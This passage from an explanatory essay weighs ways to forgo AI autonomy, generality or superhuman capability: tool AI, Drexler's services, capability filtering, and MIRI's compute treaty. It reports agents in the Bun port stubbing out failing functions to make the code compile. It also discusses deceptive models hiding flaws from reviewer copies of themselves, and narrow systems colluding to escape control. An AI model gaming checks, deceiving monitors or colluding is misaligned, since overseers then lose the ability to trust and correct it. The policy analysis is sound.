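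A limit on autonomy also doesn't change a system's goals. A permitted agent could use its permitted tools to pursue a goal its owner would hate, whereas Bengio's approach is meant to prevent such goals from arising in training. But a limit on autonomy is much easier to impose. A developer needs only an afternoon to revoke an agent's permission to run code, while nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a preference from a neural network.

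### Autonomy and power as design choices

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as something developers choose, separately from how capable the agent is. Its five levels describe the role of the user:

- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
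- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver only signs off on important actions or helps when the agent gets stuck.
- An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't redirect it.

The essay describes one agent writing a research report at each level of autonomy, with the same model and tools throughout. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. When the user is an observer, the agent plans the work, downloads and analyses the data, and delivers the finished report. Only the user's role changes, so a company could sell a highly capable agent that still asks before it acts.

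Lower levels of autonomy have drawbacks, which the essay discusses mainly as design problems. A user who has to approve many requests may stop reading them, and an agent with bad goals could exploit this by gradually getting the user to approve riskier actions. According to the essay, full autonomy might be justified when the agent works in a sealed environment or when the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

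Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make a related distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change the world around it. A crude script that holds the password to a pension fund has far more power than a brilliant stock-picking model with no brokerage account. As *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that more capable systems inevitably become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption, so they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

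Many of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor favour are already common in other industries. They include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", the practice of giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that schedules meetings would have access to the calendar but not the payroll. Unlike Mitchell and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to prohibit a type of system. They expect people to keep control of AI without drastic measures, partly because, as they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it.

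The weak point of this argument is that capability can be a means of getting power. A system that can find security flaws, as AI has done in Linux, may be able to get into accounts and computers that nobody gave it access to. Limits on a system's power work best while it is too weak to break them or would not try to.

### Karnofsky's tools and Gwern's reply

People were arguing about what would be lost by forgoing autonomy long before language models could act on their own. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections, which he set out at length, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

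Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, such as the speed of a journey. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Wherever programmers can separate these two steps, they can make the program display the action instead of executing it. He thought that general AI in this "tool mode" would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

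Karnofsky said that such a tool had no goals, but by LawZero's test it might have one, since it ranks fast routes above slow ones. The tool certainly cannot act on its ranking, so his proposal is closer to forgoing autonomy than to forgoing goals.

He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about how to make agents safe, so the sensible response was security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents. This answers the institute, but he also concedes that the tool AI approach needs enforcement.

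The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose to agents for two reasons, the first of which is economic. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and they would rather not drive. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the process down. By Amdahl's law, if people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. Better software can therefore at most double the speed of a trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human.

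Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment, or look something up. It can also choose to do nothing and function as a tool, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. The argument is only about performance, so Karnofsky could accept it and still prefer the tool for its safety.

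Gwern doubts that keeping humans in control even makes AI systems safer. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also mentions that most airline accidents now involve human error, though this is weaker evidence because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented.

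Gwern was right about the direction of the market. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies now build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. In 2026, a large software project provided some evidence on the separate question of how much people would lose by refusing agents.

### The port of Bun

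Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its developers had written about 535,000 lines of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and it suffered from memory leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, prevents many such errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising them.

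He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy wrote the code for each task, at least two others looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

None of this code worked at first. The agents ran the compiler, a program that checks code and turns it into something a computer can execute, and corrected about 16,000 errors. They then ran Bun's tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six platforms. This supports Gwern's claim that acting improves results. A tool that could only write code would have stopped at the version that didn't work, and a person would have had to run every test and report back.

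The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates the work would have taken three engineers a year, and says his team would never have done it. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since corrected. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy.

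Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the estimate of three engineer-years is his own. The task also suited AI agents unusually well. They had a working program to copy and a test suite of more than a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Most software projects begin with neither, so the port shows what supervised agents can do when success is easy to check. It is weaker evidence about work such as designing a new product.

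Under the table in Mitchell and colleagues' paper, these agents count as fully autonomous because they wrote and ran new code. But the actions that made them useful, compiling and testing, need little power over the outside world. A rule limiting that power could have permitted nearly all of this work on an isolated machine, whereas a rule against running new code would have prevented it.

### Whether one engineer was in control

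Sumner couldn't have approved each change with any care. The agents saved their work in 6,502 batches, or commits. Approving them at one minute each would have taken 108 hours, almost ten hours a day for 11 days. The busiest hour had 695 commits, which leaves about five seconds for each. Reading all the code would have taken even longer, because the port added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need some 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. By Sumner's estimate, having people read it all would still have saved labour, but a single reader would have turned an 11-day project into a year-long one, as Amdahl's law predicts.

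He supervised the process instead. About two minutes into the full run, several agents began using commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work, so he had Claude change the instructions to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He read a lot of the code beside the original, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and made the final decision to merge the new version into the project.

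Sumner kept control in an important sense. He set the goal, noticed when the agents went wrong, changed how they worked, and could have thrown the result away. Gwern's prediction that people would become useless supervisors doesn't fit this case, because Sumner's corrections mattered. But he didn't know what was in most of the new code when he accepted it. His confidence came from the tests and the AI reviewers.

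The tests were an independent check, like the second warning system in 1980. The reviewers were less independent because they were copies of the model that had written the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. Each saw only the proposed change, without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume it was wrong, which is a good way to catch honest mistakes. But if the model had wanted to hide a security flaw, its copies might have wanted to leave it in place, and ordinary tests rarely detect a deliberately concealed flaw. Nothing suggests that this happened. Still, this kind of supervision protects much better against a careless agent than against a deceptive one, and a rule that doesn't restrict an agent's goals has to account for both.

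Sumner also found that instructions were not always enough. Some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes or fill the disk, and he wrote that they needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He used the operating system to cap their memory and processor time, but the machine still crashed several times. The need for isolation favours Narayanan and Kapoor's approach of building limits into a system's surroundings, though the crashes show that such limits need testing.

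### What a regulator could observe

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would run its own tests. The agent would first attempt a set of tasks alone. If it failed, a person would give it gradually more help until it reached a pass mark, and the amount of help would determine its level.

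This doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability, because a better model needs less help to reach the same mark. A company could move its agent up a level just by replacing the model. But under the essay's proposal, an agent needs a new certificate whenever its model, tools or environment changes. AI companies update their products so often that certifiers would have to work quickly or accept that many certificates were out of date.

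An inspector could also read the scaffolding, which shows whether an agent has to stop for approval and whether it can run code that it has written, but not whether the approval is more than a formality. The essay compares an agent that earns money by itself with one that needs a single click from its user, and concludes that the two are about equally risky. To tell real approval from a formality, a regulator would need records of how long people take to decide and how often they refuse. Such records would easily expose someone who spends five seconds on each decision. The regulator could also insert harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many the approvers catch. But Sumner's supervision would look poor by these measures, since he approved very few individual actions and did his most useful work by changing the instructions.

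An agent's power is easier to inspect than attention, because a company can list the accounts, passwords, networks and spending limits it has given the agent, and an auditor can test whether the agent can exceed them. Such an audit would have found that the Bun agents could rewrite a whole program, while a person decided whether to merge their work.

All of these checks require access to whoever runs the agent. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the top level of their scale with two short commands, one that creates code and one that executes it. Anyone who has downloaded a capable model can add these commands at home, so a ban on fully autonomous agents would have to apply to those users too.

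## Forgoing generality: Drexler's services and narrow superhuman systems

Drexler's proposal limits how versatile each AI system is, whereas cutting an agent's permissions can leave it just as versatile. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that a large collection of services, each doing one bounded job, could meet every demand for advanced AI. He calls this collection Comprehensive AI Services. Some services could do their jobs far better than any person, but no single system would have to do everything.

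Drexler thinks engineers can separate learning, acting and trying to survive, which evolution combined in the human mind. When he wrote, people who worried about superintelligence usually pictured a single agent that improves itself until nobody can stop it, and he thinks this picture comes from biology.

### One job per system

Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation service takes in text, returns it in another language, and is then finished. Translating well may require knowledge of chemistry, history, sport and human motives, so he expects the best translation systems to have enormous knowledge of the world. But he would keep their task narrow. A superhuman translator of this kind isn't general, because it is competent at only one kind of task, even though its knowledge could support many others.

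Engineers can combine services, as they do in a self-driving car with separate components for vision, planning and speech. If a customer needs something no existing service can do, development services would design, train and test a new one, then monitor it in use. Drexler accepts that the whole collection would amount to general AI. He forgoes generality only in the individual system, so a rule based on his proposal would permit a collection that can do everything a general agent can.

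He also separates development from use. The translator doesn't change while it works, so its developers can test the exact version they release. Similarly, individual self-driving cars don't learn on the road. Their manufacturer can collect experience from a million cars, train an improved version centrally, and test it before sending it out.

### Why bounded services could be safer

An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, has reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any long-term plan. A translation system whose task ends in two seconds gains nothing from still existing tomorrow. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation makes such a system safer, because training that penalises wasted time and computing power removes whatever doesn't help with the task. Well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream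 about world domination". This argument is persuasive for a system trained from scratch on one task, but much weaker for a service built from a general language model, which keeps its other abilities.

Separate services are also easier to check. Developers can test a component that predicts whether people would approve of a plan without worrying that it belongs to a larger agent with a reason to deceive them. They can have several services propose designs and others look for flaws. They can also limit a service's training data, its size, and what it remembers between tasks. None of these controls requires understanding the inside of a neural network, so an inspector could verify them more easily than verify that a system has no goal.

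Drexler thinks people would lose little by giving up general agents, because customers want specific jobs done, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and no single job requires every ability. He therefore presents his model as both a description of how the AI industry already works and a recommendation.

Drexler accepts that services would leave some danger. He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make general agents easier to build. Services could also help criminals, or give people products that are pleasant but bad for them. He expects someone to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, though by then superhuman services might help with defence. His proposal would reduce the demand for general agents, but avoiding them altogether would still require an enforced ban.

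### Whether one general system would be cheaper

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the main objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

People use mostly the same mental faculties for very different tasks. Ngo argues that if many services also need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once and share them. A system that could also learn new tasks quickly would remove the need to train a new service for each one. He also doubts that every task divides neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising it, so it isn't obvious how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. The economist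 Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, likewise reads Drexler's case as a claim about how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning how far work comes in large pieces that can't usefully be split.

Drexler answered that engineers build parts and join them, rather than starting with a general system and cutting it into parts. He saw no reason why training a single network by trial and error on both witty conversation and skilful driving would improve either. He thought it would be better to give the car a component that models human behaviour in general. Children rarely chase balls onto roads but often chase them around playgrounds, so a component trained in many settings would predict a child's movements better than one trained only on roads.

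That example also shows how much a driving system gains from data about things other than driving. Drexler also describes a network that Google trained to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It used 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), no more than Google's model for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Twelve separate networks of that size would have needed 3.3 billion parameters, so sharing one network greatly reduced the number needed, even within one kind of task.

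Large language models have since strengthened Ngo's argument about cost. Bengio and colleagues say that the most advanced AI systems are generalists because learning systems benefit greatly from training on varied tasks and subjects, where knowledge of one helps with reasoning about another. Drexler has accepted that language models weaken his argument significantly but not decisively. He points out that companies still adapt general models to particular jobs and join them into larger systems.

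The port of Bun, with its separate writers and reviewers, was a system of this kind. But every copy of Claude was the same general model, so a copy assigned only to review could have done any of the other jobs. Drexler's way of organising work is therefore still in use, but with general models instead of the specialists he expected, and without the safety he hoped specialised training would provide.

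### Whether the services become an agent together

Ngo also argues that a collection of services could turn into the kind of agent Drexler wants to avoid. If one AI service gives advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The services could then merge into a system that makes its own decisions, with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

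Even without such a merger, something has to choose which services to combine for a new task. Ngo expects this overseer to need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. If it also had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

Drexler replies that a group of agents needn't behave as one agent. Its members can compete, criticise one another and have different goals, and a customer can consult one and then its rival. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares a system of services to the organisations that send spacecraft to the Moon. Competing models propose plans, and people choose among the plans with help from AI critics. Specialised systems, each with its own budget and authority, then carry out parts of the chosen plan, and other systems monitor the results. This spreads the overseer's work among many systems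 and leaves the main choices to people.

This shows that services don't have to form an agent, but they still could. Whether they do depends on who makes the choices, and the pressure to save time that Gwern described leads people to stop making them. Some customers will also want an agent, which Drexler's design doesn't provide. For example, a person who only wants more money in the bank would prefer an agent that finds its own ways to earn it.

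Suppose a company connects a service that analyses markets, one that writes advertisements, one that makes payments and one that drafts plans, and runs them in a loop until someone stops it. An inspector who examined each service separately would find only a bounded task and miss that the loop has no bounds. To prevent this, a rule would have to limit the autonomy of the scaffolding that connects the services, including how long it may run and which decisions need a person's approval. Without such a limit, forgoing generality in each system does little to stop people from assembling a general agent.

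### Narrow systems trained by a general one

Bengio and colleagues suggest a different way to use narrow AI. Developers would first build a general system without goals, such as the Scientist AI, and have it generate training data in a single domain. They would then train a narrow system on that data. If they chose the domain carefully, the narrow system would have no expertise in skills that could help it escape human control, such as persuasion and hacking. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system would be unable to escape by itself, even if it were superhuman in its domain.

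Drexler would let his translation system know anything as long as it only translated. Bengio's narrow system is supposed to be safe because its knowledge is limited. That limit gives some protection even if someone puts a bad goal in the system's scaffolding, since it would lack the skills to pursue the goal very far. Bengio and colleagues would also limit its actions to its domain, such as driving a car or operating a laboratory robot, and have the general system screen those actions for danger.

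The method doesn't avoid general AI, because a developer has to build the general system first and then keep it from people who would misuse it. It also doesn't suit every domain. Developers could probably leave persuasion and hacking out of a system that designs new alloys, but a system that finds security flaws for programmers to fix needs hacking skills, because finding a flaw is much of the work of exploiting it.

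Bengio and colleagues warn that a narrow system might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. They also warn that narrow systems could collude if they are agents that have the goal of preserving themselves. One that is skilled at persuasion and another that is skilled at hacking could achieve together what neither could alone. Nobody would have to program them to cooperate, because working together at people's expense would be rational for both if it served their goals. AI systems might also collude better than people do, since they may be able to inspect one another's workings. Copies of one system are a special concern because they may have the same goals.

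Drexler considers collusion easy to prevent. He recommends using many systems with different training, information and aims, and giving them tasks where a single honest critic can expose a deception. He would also have each system answer a question once, without remembering earlier questions or seeing what most of the others do, so that the systems have little chance to build trust.

The benefit depends heavily on how different the systems are. Suppose ten critics review a deceptive plan, and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. If their chances are independent, at least one will expose the plan about 97% of the time. If all ten are copies that succeed or fail together, the chance is still only 30%. Companies have a financial reason to use copies, because training one good model and running it many times costs less than training ten. Drexler's conditions also suit systems that answer separate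 questions better than they suit agents that work together for weeks and need to remember what the others did. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the safest AI has no agency, so they would prefer that even a narrow system have no goals.

### Hurricanes and mathematics

People lose less by forgoing generality where narrow systems perform as well as the alternatives, as one does in hurricane forecasting. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares forecasts for the Atlantic and for the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms better than all other publicly available models, and beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. The model also ranked first for the 2025 Atlantic season, with the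 official forecast second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement it equates with roughly a decade of progress in meteorology.

The model does less well at predicting a storm's strength, where it only matched the official forecasts and did worse than an older method that blends several models and corrects their biases. Its path forecasts can also change abruptly. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the model's predictions jumped back and forth while the human forecasters moved theirs steadily east. The model had the lower average error for Lowell, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the forecasters settled on the right track sooner. Officials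 deciding whether to evacuate an island need a forecast that stays reasonably stable from one update to the next. The model is therefore superhuman at predicting a storm's path, which is an important part of a forecaster's job, but people still do the rest.

Franklin's comparison included specialised forecasting models and human experts but no general AI model, so it can't show that a general model would do worse. There is little reason to expect one to do better, though, because knowing about unrelated subjects such as law or poetry wouldn't help much with forecasting the weather. TechSpot explains that DeepMind's system learns statistical patterns from decades of archived weather data and produces a forecast in minutes on standard hardware.

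In mathematics, general models overtook specialised ones. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, with extra training in mathematics, read the problems in ordinary English and solved five of the six within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour time limit. It scored 35 points, enough for gold. AI has since progressed from contests to research, as with the proof about fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues cite.

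People can check answers about equally easily in hurricane forecasting and mathematics, by comparing a forecast with the storm or having a computer check a formal proof, but developers can specify more of the necessary knowledge in advance for forecasting. Every hurricane forecast starts from the same kinds of measurements and answers the same questions. A mathematical problem can call for ideas from any branch of the subject, and solving it may involve reading, planning, writing programs and explaining the result. Narrow systems should therefore keep up best with general ones in tasks with fixed inputs and outputs and plenty of data, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. They are likely to fall behind in open-ended work such as scientific research and software development.

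Companies have invested far more in general models, so some of those models' lead in mathematics may reflect spending rather than the nature of the subject. But even AlphaProof relied on a general model, Gemini, which Google DeepMind used to translate many mathematical problems from ordinary language into the formal language AlphaProof trained on. A strict ban on general systems would have ruled out this approach, which resembles the method Bengio and colleagues propose.

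### Taking abilities out of a general model

A developer who wants the advantages of a language model could try to make it less general by removing selected abilities. One method is to filter the training data so the model never learns about a subject. Another is unlearning, which means training a finished model further to damage its knowledge of a subject while preserving the rest. Anyone with the model's weights can try to restore the ability by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on suitable text. The amount of text this takes measures how thoroughly the developer removed the ability.

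O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of training data. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats, whereas attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps.

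But the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to reason about it, so a filtered model connected to the internet can use much information that its training data lacked. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information.

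Filtering also risks removing too much, because useful documents often contain a few unwanted sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents only lowered performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

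*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) tested whether developers could make a removed ability harder to restore by working against it throughout training. It also used medicine as the stand-in. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, 20% of the text, and trained models of four sizes from scratch. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them, a method they called suppression.

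To simulate an attacker, they then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions, for three of the model sizes.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
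| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Unlearning after training added little at any size. Undoing suppression took three times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest. If that trend continued, suppression would be a much stronger defence in the far larger models that companies sell, but nobody can safely extrapolate that far from models this small. Suppression also somewhat damaged the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. In the largest model, it raised the error score by 4.09 on medical questions and 0.59 on biology questions, while filtering documents alone raised them by 1.27 and 0.44.

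Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 20 billion tokens for the largest, so even an attack that needed 2.09 million tokens used only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. But predicting medical papers well is easier than answering medical questions. On questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after a longer attack that used 0.08% as much text as the original training. The easier target may also help explain why the attack overcame document filtering so quickly here, when the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested on specialised questions resisted attack for so long.

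All three experiments removed one body of knowledge from a model that otherwise remained general. To turn a language model into narrow AI, a developer would have to remove almost everything else it could do. The skills that worry Bengio and colleagues are also harder to isolate than medicine. Persuasion appears in novels, advertisements, court records and everyday conversation, and hacking draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to remove either would probably also remove a lot of useful text.

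Building a narrow system from the start is more secure than filtering a language model's training data, and easier to inspect. An auditor can look through the training data of a hurricane model and see that it consists of weather records. With a filtered language model, the auditor has to rely on another program's judgement of hundreds of millions of documents, then test the finished model for abilities it isn't supposed to have. The effect of filtering also may not last. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse to fine-tune the model on a forbidden subject. Once it publishes them, anyone with a few million words of text on that subject and enough computing power can do the fine-tuning, so a limit on generality has to bind all of those people too.

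## Forgoing superhuman capability by treaty: the Superintelligence Statement and MIRI's draft agreement

Developers could keep general models and agents and still forgo superintelligence, by stopping before AI significantly outperforms everyone at nearly everything. Current users would lose nothing, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but it would be difficult for developers to stop soon enough.

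### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. A short introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

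The Statement has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. They could sign the Statement for different reasons, since its introduction mentions concerns ranging from unemployment to human extinction.

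The institute also released a poll of Americans in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't establish that, because people who didn't support unregulated development might have no opinion, or might want companies to build superintelligence under supervision. The 64% figure is a better guide to support for the Statement.

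The Statement would permit almost everything on the market. Developers could still build AlphaFold, today's chatbots and agents, and a general system that equalled the best human experts without clearly surpassing them. But it makes no exception for systems without goals. If the Scientist AI worked as Bengio hopes and outperformed everyone, it would be a superintelligence, and LawZero would have to wait until both conditions were met before building it. Bengio's signature is consistent with this, since he wants scientists to learn how to design AI that can't harm people before anyone builds superintelligence.

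Stuart Russell, who also signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. This description fits the first condition better than the second, which could let the public keep the prohibition in place after scientists were satisfied.

The Statement gives no procedure for deciding when either condition holds and no way to measure how close a system is to superintelligence. The definition of superintelligence also varies. Hardin's announcement describes it as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which would cover a system that beat everyone at 60% of them, while "essentially all" would not. A petition can leave these questions open, but a law against developing superintelligence has to settle them, and it has to apply before there is a superintelligent system to test.

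### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty. They work at MIRI, which holds that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and sit on an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, approve training and adjust the limits. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might need to last decades.

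Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whereas the Statement compares a system's performance with that of humans. Inspectors could not safely test whether a system meets the Article II definition, so the article also counts any unauthorised training beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. In practice, those limits determine what the treaty prohibits.

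Article IV expresses them in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs during training.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited, with the same possibility of exemption |

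In the monitored range, a developer would give the technical body its training code, supervised access to its data, and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the training run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could halt training if the model showed worrying abilities.

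These limits are strict enough to forbid a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024 that anyone can download, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low deliberately, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also wanted to allow for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same amount of compute. As a result, a developer could break a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence by training a model that is worse than human experts at most things. Aguirre's proposed ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times higher than the treaty's.

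A numerical limit in a treaty prevents some disputes. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so they didn't have to agree on which tests were too dangerous.

### Which AI stays legal

The treaty would leave existing models in use. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Companies had published the weights of many of them, so governments couldn't stop people from running them anyway. Scher and colleagues think governments could stop people from improving these models much, and the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to prevent such improvement.

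Writing a better prompt or building scaffolding doesn't change a model's parameters, so neither counts as training. The treaty would therefore do little to limit agency. A company could connect any older model to a bank account, let it write and run its own code, and stay within the law. The port of Bun would have been legal if the copies of Claude that carried it out had predated the treaty.

MIRI's draft agreement would still allow work on narrow systems. Article VIII permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and the technical body could allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP for self-driving cars, medicine or safety evaluations. Developers could keep improving a hurricane model even after it became superhuman. The treaty therefore depends on distinguishing narrow systems from general ones.

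The Scientist AI would be in a harder position, because LawZero wants to train a general system from scratch with a new method. LawZero would need an exemption to train above 10^24 FLOP, and in the monitored range it would need the technical body to add its method to the approved list. The treaty doesn't distinguish between general models with goals and those without, so it could hold back both equally. Small safety experiments would be unaffected. For example, the largest model in Glarou and Jaggi's study of removed abilities took about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is around an eightieth of the amount that triggers monitoring.

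Because the treaty leaves existing models legal, it permits more the later it comes into force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the models of the time didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from late 2026, reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. Governments that signed the draft now would have to restrict the use of the newest models or accept the risk that running them would speed up the creation of superintelligence, which the drafters thought was still avoidable.

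### Counting chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on computation because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the advanced processors in them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Under Article VI, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

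Article V covers chips that people already own. Anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility. An H100 is an NVIDIA chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register such clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. People would still own their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

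The number 16 comes from the training limits. A chip can work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume that it spends half its capacity on useful work. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need:

- 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins
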